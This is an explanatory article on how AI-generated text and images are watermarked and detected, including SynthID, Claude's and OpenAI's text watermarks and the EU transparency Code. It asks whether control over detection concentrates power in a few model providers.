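# Does detecting AI-generated content concentrate power in a few model providers?

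## How AI-generated content is detected and where control can arise

Generative AI systems produce text, images, audio and video that people often cannot tell from human work. AI content detection means determining, after the fact, whether such a system made or altered a particular item. Teachers want to know this about essays, and editors about photographs. AI developers also have reason to care because training new models on AI output can make those models worse, as Srinivasan noted in *Detecting AI fingerprints* (2024).

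Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required companies that provide generative AI systems to mark their output in machine-readable form and make it detectable as AI-generated, with a transition period for older systems. The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) sets out one way to comply.

Most detection of AI-generated content relies on watermarks, signed metadata or classifiers. These techniques differ in what a person needs to run a check and in who can withhold it.

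### Watermarks

A watermark is a pattern built into generated content that software can detect but people do not notice. In text, the pattern lies in the choice of words. A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word, which the model handles as a number. In an example from *How Claude's Text Watermarking Works* (Raschka, 2026), the phrase "The capital of Germany is" becomes five numbers, and the model then adds the token for "Berlin".

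Some sentences give a language model a real choice of next word. After "The weather today was cold and", either "overcast" or "grey" would work, and normally a random number decides between them. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) describes how, when the company watermarks the output of Claude, its family of models, a secret key combined with the few preceding words decides instead. A reader sees nothing unusual, but someone with the key can calculate how well the passage's word choices fit it. The data a program needs for that calculation is the detection key.

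Evidence of a watermark in text builds up over many small word choices, so detection is weak in short passages and in those where accuracy dictates the wording. Images leave more room for hidden patterns. OpenAI embeds Google's SynthID watermark in the pixels of images its tools generate.

A detection key works for only one provider's models. Anthropic's key can give the likelihood that Claude had a part in a text, but it cannot establish that a person or a competitor's model wrote it. Srinivasan noted in 2024 that, without coordination, someone with a text of unknown origin has to try one detector after another and may still miss the right one.

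Providers have little control over watermarking in open-weight models, whose parameters (the numbers set during training) anyone can download and run. In most schemes, the code that picks each token adds the watermark, and a person who runs the model at home can delete that code. *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (Puccetti, 2026), a study for the Commission, describes methods that write the watermark into the parameters. These methods tend to need longer texts for reliable detection, and further training can remove the watermark. Watermarking therefore works best on models that companies run on their own servers, where they control both the marking and the detection.

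### Signed metadata

Provenance metadata is information attached to a file that records where the file came from and how it was changed. Anyone can write a false record, so useful provenance metadata carries a digital signature.

A digital signature uses two keys, a private key that the signer keeps secret and a public key that the signer publishes. To sign a photograph, the signer's software computes a hash, a short string derived from the file that changes if the file changes, and signs the hash with the private key. Anyone with the public key can then confirm, without knowing any secret, that the matching private key produced the signature and that nobody has altered the file since.

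Most of the industry records provenance in one format, the Content Credential, which follows the standard of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). Anthropic attaches Content Credentials to the image files Claude produces, and any C2PA-aware program can read them. But OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) lists ordinary events that can destroy the record, including uploads, resizing, file format changes and screenshots. The metadata is even less durable for plain text, because copying and pasting leaves it behind.

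A valid signature also does not show that the signer is trustworthy, since a fraudster can own a key pair. Checking programs therefore use a trust list, which names the certificate issuers whose signatures they accept.

### Classifiers, logs and false positives

A classifier estimates from the content alone whether AI made it. Puccetti describes two main designs for text. Developers can train a program on large collections of labelled human and machine writing, or they can use a language model to measure how predictable each word is, because machine text tends to be more predictable than human text. Neither design requires a provider's key, so independent companies such as GPTZero and Pangram can sell the service. But classifiers that do well on curated test collections do less well on real material, and paraphrasing often defeats them. The Code calls this forensic detection and leaves it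 optional, because its drafters judged it too immature to meet the legal requirements.

A provider can also log everything its model writes and search the log for passages that resemble a submitted text. Under the Code, logging is optional and not sufficient on its own. Puccetti warns that storing all output conflicts with users' right to have their data deleted.

Watermark detectors and classifiers produce estimates, so somebody has to choose the score at which an item counts as AI-made. The false-positive rate is the share of unmarked or human-made items that a detector wrongly flags. Researchers usually report performance at a rate of 1%. At that rate, a university that checks 20,000 honest essays should expect about 200 false accusations. Srinivasan doubted that 1% would be good enough for education or spam filtering, and Puccetti notes that a provider with heavy traffic may want fewer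 than one error in a million. Lowering the rate usually means missing more AI text, and whoever sets the threshold makes that trade-off for everyone whose work is checked.

### Three kinds of power

One kind of power is deciding who may run a check. Under the Code, a provider can run its detector as an online service, distribute it as a program, or publish a specification from which others can build one. Someone who has the program can run it on a laptop without further permission, but checks made through the online service go through the provider's machines, so the provider can limit or refuse them.

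The Code limits that discretion. Detection must be free, although providers with fewer than a million monthly users may bill for heavy use where running the detector is costly. If the general public may encounter the content, the detector must generally be open to them. The large exception is free-form text, where watermarks are less reliable. Until better methods arrive, providers may restrict text detection to verified experts with a legitimate need, such as regulators, journalists, researchers and civil society groups. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* describes such an arrangement. Its text detector is in private preview, and organisations apply through a request form. Stellman (2026), in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)*, points out that most people therefore cannot test for the mark. Security is a reason for some restriction, since uncontrolled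 access to a detector can help people attack the watermark.

Someone also has to decide whose marks count as trusted. When OpenAI opened its public image checker in May 2026, the tool covered only content from OpenAI's own products. OpenAI says it checks for a SynthID watermark originating from the company or a "trusted" C2PA manifest, which is the signed record inside a Content Credential. A checking program will not treat a small camera maker's or new AI company's signature as trusted, even if it is cryptographically valid, when the program's trust list omits the company's certificate issuer.

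The last kind of power is deciding whether content is delivered, labelled or hidden. Whoever runs the channel has this power and needs no key to use it, since a platform can use a classifier or read whatever metadata survives. *If reliable AI content detection tools become available, should we use them?*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, describes social media companies as a natural point for controlling the spread of AI content. It proposes that the law require them to scan for it and that users choose how much of it they see. It also argues that the companies that build generative AI are in the best position to supply reliable detectors.

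Some companies both provide AI tools and run the services through which people receive content. Google develops the Gemini models and SynthID, and it also runs the Chrome browser, Google Search and Gmail. Microsoft offers its Copilot assistant alongside a browser, a search engine and a mail service. Such a company can decide who runs a check, which marks its software recognises and what happens to a message afterwards. It could also use detection results in its mail filter or search ranking without asking anyone else, though common ownership does not prove that any company does this.

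### One newsletter, many decisions

Suppose two people in Ghent publish a weekly newsletter about local planning disputes. They write it in Dutch and use Claude to translate it for an English edition. This week's lead photograph shows the town hall, and the editor used ChatGPT to remove a parked van from the foreground.

OpenAI makes the first decisions. ChatGPT adds a SynthID watermark and a Content Credential to the edited picture, whether or not the publisher wants them. OpenAI also decides how much the credential reveals. The Code encourages providers to record the kind of edit, such as the removal of an object, but does not require it. A reader may therefore learn that AI removed something, or only that AI was involved.

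Anthropic has similar control over the English text. Light proofreading leaves few words to carry a watermark, but Claude chooses every word of a translation, so the watermark can be strong even though two people did all the reporting. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) raised the same point about press releases that people draft and Claude only tidies or translates. To find out how a detector would classify their article, the publishers must apply for access. Media organisations are among those eligible, but a two-person newsletter must first convince Anthropic that it is one.

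Next, the mailing service shrinks the photograph to save bandwidth, which removes the Content Credential. The watermark probably remains, since it is designed to survive such handling, but it is less informative than the credential. It can show the publisher that the picture passed through an OpenAI tool, but not that the only change was removing a van.

The subscribers' mail companies then decide whether the newsletter reaches the inbox or the junk folder, as they have done with bulk mail for decades. If a subscriber shares the article, a social network decides whether to put an AI label on it and how widely to show it, and a search engine decides where to rank the web version. The Code encourages signatories that run platforms or search engines to preserve metadata about AI content, but it does not specifically mention mail services.

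A sceptical reader can upload the photograph to OpenAI's checker and get a positive result. For the text, they will probably have to settle for a commercial classifier whose vendor sets the detection threshold.

The publishers do keep one decision, which is whether to print a label. According to the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026), the AI Act also requires clear labels on deepfakes and on certain published AI text. Anda Bologa of CEPA, a policy research institute, notes an exception for content that has undergone genuine human review or editorial control. The publishers may therefore be entitled to print their translation without a label, but anyone with access to the detector could still identify Claude from the watermark.

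### Three tests

Whether a detection method hands someone lasting control depends on how easily others can get around that person, and three tests bring this out.

A newcomer needs permission to take part if it must get a competitor's key or a place on a list that incumbents keep. The newcomer might be a new AI company, the maker of a new checking program or a publisher like the one in Ghent. Having to follow a published technical standard is a burden, sometimes a heavy one, but it does not require anyone's permission.

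Another checker gives users a real alternative only if it can reach its own answer. If a website forwards every query to the provider's detector, the provider still makes the judgment. Two classifiers from unrelated companies are real alternatives, even if both are mediocre.

A wrong result is hard to challenge. Bologa worries about employers, publishers and recruiters who treat a watermark as proof of cheating, when it shows only that AI was used on the text. The accused person needs to see the evidence, have someone else examine it, and reach a person with the authority to reverse the decision. *AI Is Watermarking Its Own Words*, a client alert from the law firm ArentFox Schiff, states that only the holder of the secret key can run the test, so nobody can confirm the result independently. The Code partly helps by requiring providers to supply, on request, the detection result as a signed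 file with a hash of the content, an identifier for the detector and a timestamp. A writer can use that file to prove what the detector reported about a particular text, but not that the detector was wrong. Finding no watermark with a different detector will not clear the writer either, because AI text can lack a detectable watermark if it is short, heavily edited or produced by a model that doesn't add one.

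## Why checking a text watermark takes a secret key

The text watermarks in Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude both use SynthID-Text, a method from Google DeepMind. The same secret key guides the model's word choices as it writes and lets a detector recognise those choices afterwards.

Google DeepMind announced the method in *Watermarking AI-generated text and video with SynthID* (2024). Five months later, *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) described it in full in *Nature*. Google also released the method as open-source software (Axios, *Google DeepMind open sources its AI text watermarking tool*, 2024). Anyone can therefore study the method or build a watermark with their own key, but that does not help them read Gemini's watermark or Claude's.

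Anthropic traces this family of methods to a 2022 proposal by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. The methods don't change the probabilities the model assigns to words, only the source of the randomness used to choose among them. Anthropic compares this to playing Monopoly with the digits of pi instead of dice. The moves still look random, but someone who knows pi and has a record of the game can work out that the rolls came from pi.

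### How the key picks a word

Before the model writes each token, a program runs the secret key and the previous four tokens through a hash function, which produces a number called the seed. The same key and the same four tokens always produce the same seed, but nobody can predict it without the key.

The program then uses the seed to give every possible next token one score for each round of a knockout tournament. Each score is 0 or 1 with equal probability.

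The model draws candidate tokens according to its usual probabilities, so a likely token may appear more than once. In each round, candidates meet in pairs, and the one with the higher score for that round advances, with ties broken at random. The winner of the final round becomes the next token.

A tournament with two rounds needs four candidates. Suppose the text so far is "The weather today was cold and", and the model draws "overcast", "grey", "overcast" again and "windy". The key and the preceding tokens happen to give these scores:

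| Candidate | Round 1 score | Round 2 score |
|---|---|---|
| overcast | 0 | 1 |
| grey | 1 | 0 |
| windy | 1 | 1 |

In round 1, "grey" beats one "overcast" and "windy" beats the other, each by 1 to 0. In round 2, "windy" beats "grey" by 1 to 0, so the model writes "windy". Readers have no reason to find the word odd, since it was one of the model's own candidates. If the preceding four tokens were different, the scores would be different too, and "overcast" might win.

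The tournament does not favour particular words in the long run, because both contestants in a pair are drawn in the same way and fair coin tosses favour neither beforehand. In an example from Every's *How Claude’s Text Watermarks Work*, a word with a 70% chance of appearing still appears about 70% of the time. Dathathri and colleagues also describe a version with more than two contestants in each match, which leaves a stronger mark but lowers the quality of the text. Google did not choose it for Gemini.

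Most of the experiments used 30 rounds. A literal tournament of that size would need more than a billion candidates for every token, so the software can instead calculate how each round changes the probabilities. On Gemma 7B, a small open-weight Google model, this added 0.57% to the time needed to generate a token.

Before adopting the watermark, Google tested its effect on quality with live users. It sent a random share of Gemini queries to a watermarked model and an equal number to an unwatermarked one, then compared thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings across about 20 million responses. The thumbs-up rates differed by 0.01% and the thumbs-down rates by 0.02%. Both differences slightly favoured the watermarked model, but neither was statistically significant. In a smaller test, raters compared answers to 3,000 questions side by side and had no significant preference.

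These results are from 2024 and apply to the models of that time, and the live test counted only users who chose to rate a response. Anthropic reports finding no effect on Claude's content, creativity or readability in its internal tests. Dathathri and colleagues did find one drawback, which is that a watermarked model's answers to the same question vary somewhat less.

### What the detector counts

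To check a text, the detector uses the key and the four preceding tokens to recompute the seed for each token, then looks up that token's scores. With T tokens and m rounds, it averages all m × T scores. The average should be about one half for unmarked text, whose author chose the words without regard to the key, and higher for watermarked text, because high-scoring tokens won the tournaments.

This calculation does not use the language model, so a check takes little compute. A provider could let someone else run it without handing over the model, because the key is the only valuable thing in the detector.

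The statistics are easiest to follow with a single round. Count a token as a hit if its score is 1. An unmarked text of T scored tokens will have about T/2 hits, and the standard deviation, which measures how far chance usually moves the count, is √(T/4). The detection statistic is the distance from the expected count in standard deviations:

z = (hits − T/2) / √(T/4)

Suppose a text has 130 hits in 200 tokens. An unmarked text would have about 100 by chance, with a standard deviation of √50, or about 7.1. The z-score is therefore 30 / 7.1, or about 4.2. About one in 75,000 unmarked texts would have this many hits or more.

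Whether 130 hits counts as a match still depends on the threshold. A false-positive rate of 1% requires 117 hits, so the text counts as a match. The rate of one in a million that Puccetti mentions for providers with heavy traffic requires 134 hits, so the same text would not count.

Short texts give weak evidence even when the watermark works normally. A 40-token paragraph with the same proportion of hits (26 of 40) has a z of only 1.9, and about one unmarked paragraph in 25 would score at least that high. For a given proportion of hits, doubling z takes four times as much text.

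Factual text is also difficult because the two candidates in a match are often the same word, and the key can influence the result only when they differ. If they differ, there is a three-in-four chance that at least one has a score of 1, which makes the winner a hit. If they are the same, the chance of a hit is one half.

Anthropic gives the example of "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", which only "Mathematica" can follow. If the model is 99% sure of a word, two draws will match about 98% of the time, and the chance of a hit rises only from 50% to about 50.5%. A text made entirely of such words would need more than 180,000 tokens to reach a z-score of 4.2. Code has the same problem wherever a different term would break the program, although comments leave more choice.

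Each extra round gets more evidence from a token but leaves less choice for later rounds, so the gains shrink. Dathathri and colleagues also note that larger and more advanced models tend to concentrate probability on fewer possible next words, which leaves less room for a watermark. Their published detection tests used open-weight models with two to seven billion parameters, so the results don't show how much text a university would need for a reliable check on a current Claude model. Anthropic had published neither a false-positive rate nor a minimum length, according to a critical August 2026 article in GeekWire.

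Rewriting weakens the evidence by replacing the chosen words. It also changes the scores of the next few tokens, because their seeds depended on the original words. Suppose a rewrite leaves the scores of half the tokens in the 200-token example intact. That half should still produce about 65 hits, but the other half should produce only the 50 expected by chance. The total of 115 gives a z of 2.1, just short of the 1% threshold. A longer document rewritten to the same degree might retain enough evidence, and GeekWire cites research on similar watermarks that remained detectable after strong human paraphrasing once there was enough text.

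### Why providers guard the key

Anyone who can calculate which tokens score 1 can check a text for the watermark. They can also forge the watermark by writing a text that favours those tokens, which the detector will then wrongly attribute to the model. Digital signatures avoid this problem by using one key to sign and another to check. Some experimental text watermarks do the same, but SynthID-Text does not.

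Keeping the key secret protects writers as well as Anthropic. If Anthropic published it, a positive result would soon be very weak evidence that Claude wrote the text. People who had used Claude could plausibly blame a forger, and a malicious person could add Claude's watermark to an innocent writer's work.

Letting people use the detector without seeing the key is safer than sharing the key, but each answer still reveals a little about which word choices the key favours. Someone with unlimited queries could learn enough to help them forge or remove the watermark. A provider can limit the number of queries, return a simple verdict instead of an exact score, or verify who its users are. These defences work only if the detector stays on machines the provider controls, so the provider usually also receives the texts people want to check.

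Anthropic lets anyone check a file, though not text, on its public web page *Check if a file was made with Claude*. The page looks for a Content Credential, the signed record described earlier. The check runs in the visitor's browser, and the file never leaves their device. Anthropic can offer this to everyone because reading the credential requires no secret.

A secret key does not prevent every false attribution. Puccetti points out that a watermark robust enough to survive editing will also survive edits that change the meaning. A third party could therefore edit a watermarked text to say something harmful, and the watermark would still identify the provider as the source. Signed metadata does not have this weakness, but it is much easier to remove.

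Security is a strong reason to keep the key secret and restrict bulk access. It is a weaker reason to turn away someone who wants to check one disputed essay, because a single answer reveals almost nothing about the key. But it is hard to limit each person to a few checks when one person can open many accounts. Even a few checks let users find out whether an edited text still carries the watermark. A provider that opens its detector to individuals has to verify their identities or accept some of this risk.

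### Who may check text from Claude

Anthropic announced its text watermark on 14 August 2026. The watermark applies to supported models worldwide, including when customers use them through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services. Anthropic says this is because it did not yet have a durable way to limit the watermark by region. It has since added the watermark to many older models, but in six of them the watermark may be unreliable if a developer changes the default settings that control how the model picks words.

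At first nobody outside the company could check for the mark. Anthropic opened its detector to selected organisations around the start of September, according to Renascence's *Anthropic opens Claude AI text detection to regulators, media, fact-checkers, and others* (2026). The detector is still in private preview. Anthropic lists these groups as examples of eligible organisations:

- regulators and law enforcement
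- media organisations and fact-checkers
- independent researchers and educational organisations
- EU civil society groups

Selected businesses can also get access if they need to check their own Claude output to comply with the AI Act. The list does not include individuals who want to check their own writing.

Anthropic bases these terms on its commitments under the EU's Code of Practice, which allows providers to restrict text detection. Anthropic gives no security argument for the restriction on its help page, although the risks of open access would support one. The company says it plans to expand access over time but gives no date.

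The terms give the two sides of a dispute unequal access. A university can apply to check a student's essay, but the student has no obvious way to apply. A newspaper can check a freelance writer's article, but the writer would probably have to ask the newspaper for the result.

Even with access to Claude's detector, a person could not use Anthropic's key to check text from other companies' models. Google does not offer a public detector for Gemini text either. Opace, a marketing agency, checked Google's documentation on 30 October 2026 and found that the company's public tools accepted images, video and audio but not text.

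### OpenAI's change of course

OpenAI had a text watermark detector long before the EU required one. It confirmed this in August 2024, after a report in *The Wall Street Journal*, but did not release the detector. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI has a "highly accurate" ChatGPT text detector* (2024), the company found that the detector worked well on paraphrased text but poorly after larger changes such as translation. OpenAI considered it "trivial" to get around and worried that it could unfairly affect some groups, including non-native speakers.

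OpenAI also had commercial reasons for caution. Willison (2024), a software developer who writes about AI, quoted the newspaper's account of two surveys that OpenAI ran in April 2023. People around the world supported an AI detection tool by four to one. But 69% of ChatGPT users expected such technology to lead to false accusations, and nearly 30% said they would use ChatGPT less if it had watermarks and a rival did not. Willison concluded that watermarking put a company at a disadvantage without stopping determined cheats, who could switch to another model. A legal duty on every provider in the EU market removes much of that disadvantage there.

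When OpenAI backed the EU Code in June 2026, *Supporting Europe's work in ensuring a trustworthy AI ecosystem* (2026) described watermarks for its images but mentioned none for text. On 5 October, the company announced that it would watermark text for EU users of ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex. Developers anywhere who build on OpenAI's models can also turn on the system, called textGrain (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users*).

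OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes text watermarking and detection as early technologies with significant limitations. OpenAI is giving researchers access to its detector first. Southern (2026) reports in *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In* that OpenAI found in its own tests that editing can weaken the watermark.

A missing watermark is harder to interpret because Anthropic and OpenAI mark text in different sets of countries. Someone in Boston who drafts a letter with a current Claude model will usually get marked text, but not with ChatGPT, because OpenAI's automatic marking covers only the EU. A checker who finds no mark cannot tell whether the writer worked alone or used a model that doesn't mark text in that country.

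### The position of an accused writer

Suppose a university runs a student's essay through Claude's detector and gets a positive result. The student says she wrote it herself.

One advantage of a watermark over a classifier is that the key's scores do not depend on writing style, so an unusual or simple style does not make a chance match more likely. Dathathri and colleagues note that classifiers may have higher false-positive rates for non-native speakers. With a watermark, the provider can calculate the risk of a chance match and set a strict threshold. It can also let the detector return "uncertain" in borderline cases, an option that Dathathri and colleagues tested.

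The university can also wrongly accuse a student when the detector correctly finds a watermark. Like the publishers in Ghent, she may have asked Claude to translate her own work, or quoted a long passage that Claude produced. People who write in a second language may use Claude to translate more often, so they could face more accusations even if chance errors affect everyone equally.

To defend herself, the student might want to know the score and the threshold. She could ask for a check of essays she wrote before Claude existed, which would show whether the detector wrongly flags her work. If the essay is long enough, checking its sections separately might show that the watermark comes from a quotation. All of this requires access to the detector, so she depends on the university to cooperate or on Anthropic to make an exception.

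An independent examiner could run these tests for both sides without giving the public access. Anthropic already lists independent researchers as eligible, so this would need only a modest change to its terms. The examiner could catch cases where the university submitted the wrong text or misread the result, but would still rely on Anthropic's detector, so a fault in it would affect both checks. The examiner would need the key itself to repeat the calculation independently, and every additional copy of the key makes a leak more likely.

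## How Google's SynthID became a watermark shared by rivals

Google published its text watermarking method, so Anthropic could build it into Claude with its own key. Google has not released the equivalent software for images, audio and video. A company that wants SynthID in those formats has to partner with Google, and several competitors have.

### Who uses it

Google DeepMind first released SynthID on 29 August 2023 as a test for some business customers of Imagen, Google's image generator, according to a history of the system on the marketing news site PPC Land. Google extended it to video in May 2024. The chip company NVIDIA became the first industry partner in early 2025, when it began using SynthID to mark videos from its Cosmos models, according to Google's *SynthID Detector*.

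OpenAI's decision mattered more, because ChatGPT competes directly with Gemini. OpenAI started adding SynthID to images on 19 May 2026 and to audio on 31 July. Also on 19 May, Google announced two more adopters, the South Korean internet company Kakao and the voice-generation company ElevenLabs, in a post that traeai reproduced in full as *Making it easier to understand how content was created and edited*. In July, *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* (Massin, 2026) also listed Apple as a partner.

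| Company | What carries the watermark | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Images, video and audio from its own models | Images from August 2023, video from May 2024 |
| NVIDIA | Video from Cosmos models | Early 2025 |
| OpenAI | Images and audio from ChatGPT and its developer interface, and images from Codex | Images from 19 May 2026, audio from 31 July 2026 |
| Kakao | Google's announcement gives no content type | Announced May 2026 |
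| ElevenLabs | Google's announcement gives no content type | Announced May 2026 |
| Apple | Google's announcement gives no content type | Named as a partner in July 2026, with detection still to come in October |

Google had marked more than 10 billion items with SynthID by May 2025 and, according to Google's *How we’re bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app*, more than 20 billion by that November. By May 2026 the total was over 100 billion images and videos, plus 60,000 years of audio. That figure covers Google's own models and products, so the system was already very large when OpenAI joined. By October 2026 the total, which now included partners' output, had passed 180 billion, according to gen-ai.news' *Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks* (2026).

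### The prediction that competition would prevent watermarking

In 2023, before Google launched SynthID, *Watermarking is a No-Go*, a letter in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, argued that AI companies would not watermark their output. According to the letter, a watermark may benefit society but drives customers away from the company that adds it. Marketers who expect search engines to demote AI text will prefer a provider that does not watermark, and so will students who are not allowed to use AI. A national law would not solve the problem, because providers in other countries could ignore it. Only a company with a monopoly or near-monopoly could add watermarks without losing much of its market, and the letter did not favor that outcome.

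For text, the prediction held for more than two years. *Position* (2025), a paper on companies' incentives to watermark, found that by October 2025 only Google had deployed a text watermark. OpenAI's decision not to release its detector fits the letter's reasoning, given how ChatGPT users answered OpenAI's 2023 survey.

The prediction was wrong for images. Google and OpenAI compete for the same users and neither has a monopoly, yet both mark their images. EU law probably explains part of this. OpenAI began marking images less than three months before the EU's marking duty took effect, and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

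But the law may not be the whole explanation, since OpenAI limits only its automatic text watermark to the EU and marks images everywhere. A single worldwide system may be easier to run. The marketer and student in the letter also both wanted to hide AI-written text, and people who generate pictures may care less about an invisible mark, though none of these companies has published a survey that would show whether they do.

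The letter's concern about providers outside the law's reach still applies to open-weight models, but its link between watermarking and market power has turned out differently. Google's rivals adopted watermarking without Google first having to dominate image generation, and their adoption gave Google a central position in detection.

### Who can read a partner's watermark

SynthID's image watermark uses two neural networks. The encoder slightly changes the pixels of a finished picture, and the decoder later checks for those changes. Because the encoder works on finished pictures, it does not depend on the model that made them. Google chose this design so that one encoder could serve all its current and future models. This also makes it easy to add the watermark to another company's pictures.

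The decoder produces a score for whether a watermark is present and tries to recover a payload, a hidden string of bits that distinguishes deployments or customers. The version for partners, SynthID-O, hides 136 bits in a picture of 512 by 512 pixels. If heavy editing has damaged the payload, the decoder can still detect the watermark but may not be able to identify whose it is.

Google DeepMind tested SynthID-O against 30 kinds of alteration, including cropping, compression and added noise. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the decoder detected 99.72% of the watermarks under worst-case alterations, compared with 83.37% for the next best method. If Google's own results are accurate, OpenAI had a good technical reason to use a competitor's watermark for its images.

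In this system, the detection key is the trained decoder together with the data that links each payload to a company. Neither Google nor OpenAI says in its SynthID announcements or help pages who holds the key for OpenAI's images. OpenAI's checking page can recognise these images, which could mean either that OpenAI has a copy of the decoder or that the page sends each file to Google and displays the result.

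Google's public SynthID Detector reports OpenAI's watermark, so Google can read it. No public tool shows that OpenAI can read Google's. OpenAI's tools report only signals from OpenAI, and it is not publicly known whether this is a choice, a contract term or a technical limit.

Whether OpenAI has its own copy of the decoder would matter if the partnership ended. OpenAI could use its copy to keep checking the images it had already released, but without one it would depend on Google to check them, even after switching to a different watermark for new images. The encoder fixes the version of the watermark when an image is made, so a new decoder from another supplier would not recognise the old images.

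Control of the encoder also matters, because anyone who could run it with OpenAI's payload could put OpenAI's mark on a photograph that no OpenAI tool had created or edited.

### Where people can check a file

Most people first encountered SynthID checks in the Gemini app, which began checking images in November 2025 and video that December. By May 2026, people had used it for 50 million checks. Google then added checks to Search and planned to add them to Chrome. The news site Indicator reported that people could ask about a file in Lens, AI Mode, Circle to Search and Gemini in Chrome.

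The Gemini app requires a Google account and allows about 10 image checks, 10 video checks and 10 audio checks in any 24 hours. According to Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*, the app recognises SynthID only in content from Google's own tools. It can also read another company's Content Credential if the file still has one.

This can mislead someone who doesn't know which tool to try. The Ghent newsletter's photograph has an OpenAI watermark but lost its Content Credential on the way to subscribers. A subscriber who asks Gemini about the photograph will learn only that Gemini found no Google watermark.

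Google also overstates what a negative result means. Its help page says that if Gemini finds no watermark, Google's AI did not create or edit the image. But the same page later says that repeated alterations can make a watermark undetectable, so a negative result cannot rule out Google's AI.

OpenAI's public checking page now accepts audio and PDFs as well as images. For PDFs, it reads signed metadata because PDFs have no SynthID watermark. OpenAI says it does not store uploads unless the law requires it, and does not train models on them.

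Developers can build the same check into their own software. OpenAI's *Content provenance* sets strict rate limits and forbids repeated queries aimed at reverse-engineering or removing a watermark. Organisations can apply for higher limits, which OpenAI grants case by case for public-interest work such as fact-checking and newsroom verification. Commercial fraud prevention and reselling the checks as part of a detection service do not qualify.

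Google's SynthID Detector is the only one of these tools that reads several companies' SynthID marks. Google opened it to selected testers in May 2025, with a waiting list for journalists, media professionals and researchers. Google DeepMind asked applicants for the name and web address of their news outlet in its *SynthID Detector onboarding form*. Kohli (2026) announced a version for everyone on 7 October 2026 in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*.

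The Detector covers media from Google, OpenAI, NVIDIA and Kakao. Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* lists Apple as coming "soon" but does not mention ElevenLabs, which Google had named as an adopter five months earlier. The Detector does not look for other companies' watermarks or assess whether a picture looks artificial.

*Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026) reports that users can upload files in 20 formats. The Detector tells users whether it found a watermark in an image, and for video and audio it also marks the segments that contain one. Google warns that in very rare cases the Detector may flag a file that never had a watermark, and advises people to collect more than one piece of evidence before making a decision.

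Use is free but subject to daily limits, and the terms prohibit automated bulk checks. Google deletes an uploaded file after returning the result but keeps a fingerprint of it for 24 hours. Rijo doesn't report what the fingerprint is for. Google may use it to detect when somebody uploads many slightly altered copies of the same picture, which is how an attacker might search for a way to remove the watermark.

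Google reports 1 million verification requests a day, apparently across all its checking tools. Between 19 May and 7 October 2026, the reported total of marked files rose by about 80 billion, or nearly 570 million a day, so people made roughly one check for every 570 new watermarks.

### Why many detectors lead to one

Separate detectors are laborious to use, as heise online complained in its May 2026 article *Finally uniform AI labeling?*. Each extra tool takes time and may have its own account, file limits and daily quota.

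Extra detectors also create a statistical problem. Suppose that thirty AI companies each have a detector with a false-positive rate of 1%, and that the detectors make their mistakes independently. A genuine photograph has a 99% chance of passing any one of them. Its chance of passing all thirty is 0.99 multiplied by itself thirty times:

0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.74

So there is a 26% chance that at least one detector wrongly flags the photograph.

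Most of the pictures flagged in a newsroom could be genuine. Suppose readers send it 1,000 pictures, of which 900 are genuine and 100 come from one of the thirty companies. About 234 of the genuine pictures would be flagged by at least one detector. If the correct detector catches 95% of the AI pictures, the newsroom would have about 330 flagged pictures, roughly seven in ten of them genuine. A single detector that covered all thirty companies with a 1% error rate would flag only nine genuine pictures.

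The combined rate would stay at 1%, however, if all thirty detectors made mistakes on the same photographs. A good image watermark can also have a false positive rate well below 1%. At 0.1%, the rate Google used in its test of SynthID-O, thirty independent detectors would wrongly flag about 3% of genuine pictures.

Thirty detectors on one website would still produce too many false positives between them unless the operator tightened each detector's threshold. For a combined false positive rate of 1%, each detector could wrongly flag only about one genuine picture in 3,000, so it would probably miss more AI pictures. A shared watermark is a simpler solution because the decoder can test for it once and then use the payload to identify the company.

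Convenience and accuracy together produce a network effect. Each new partner gives people another reason to use the SynthID Detector, and the more people use it, the more a new AI company gains by having its content recognised there. A company with a separate watermark can publish its own detector, but few people will think to try it on a picture they know nothing about.

A shared watermark also gives attackers a shared target. In 2026, Indicator and the European Broadcasting Union both noted that people were offering tools they said could remove SynthID. In March, the independent developer Alosh Denny published an analysis of about 123,000 Gemini images and reported finding fixed frequencies in the watermark and disrupting them with no visible loss of quality. In principle, the same knowledge could help someone forge the watermark. PPC Land cautions that nobody had independently replicated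 the work, which covered Google's images and not those of its partners. An attack that also worked on the partners' version could weaken detection for several companies at once.

### What Google gains

Google sets the terms for using the Detector, where the public can check several competitors' content in one place. Simons (2026), in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*, objected that the Detector required people to sign in with a Google, Apple or OpenAI account. A Google representative confirmed that there was no other way.

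The ban on automated bulk checks has a larger effect. A start-up that wanted to check every picture newspapers receive for every known watermark could not build its service on the free Detector. OpenAI would let the start-up use its developer interface at the default limits but would not consider a resale business for higher ones. Google offers businesses a separate AI Content Detection API, which it launched with a group of chosen partners. Some limit is reasonable because unlimited queries can help attackers, as the previous section explained. But the limits also mean that an independent company can offer a broad watermark-checking service only if the providers agree.

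Google also learns which files people suspect. To check a file, a person has to sign in and upload it to Google, which keeps a fingerprint of it for the next day. A reporter might not want to share an unpublished photograph this way, particularly if the story is about Google. The short retention period limits the risk, and there is no public evidence that Google uses these requests for anything else. Checking the file on the reporter's own computer would avoid the disclosure, but Google has not released a decoder that could do this.

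Google's control of popular products gives it an advantage that would be hard for a rival detector to match. People can ask about a picture in Search or Chrome without knowing that SynthID exists. In the Gemini app, at least, the check covers only Google's SynthID marks. The Detector that covers several companies' marks is on a separate website.

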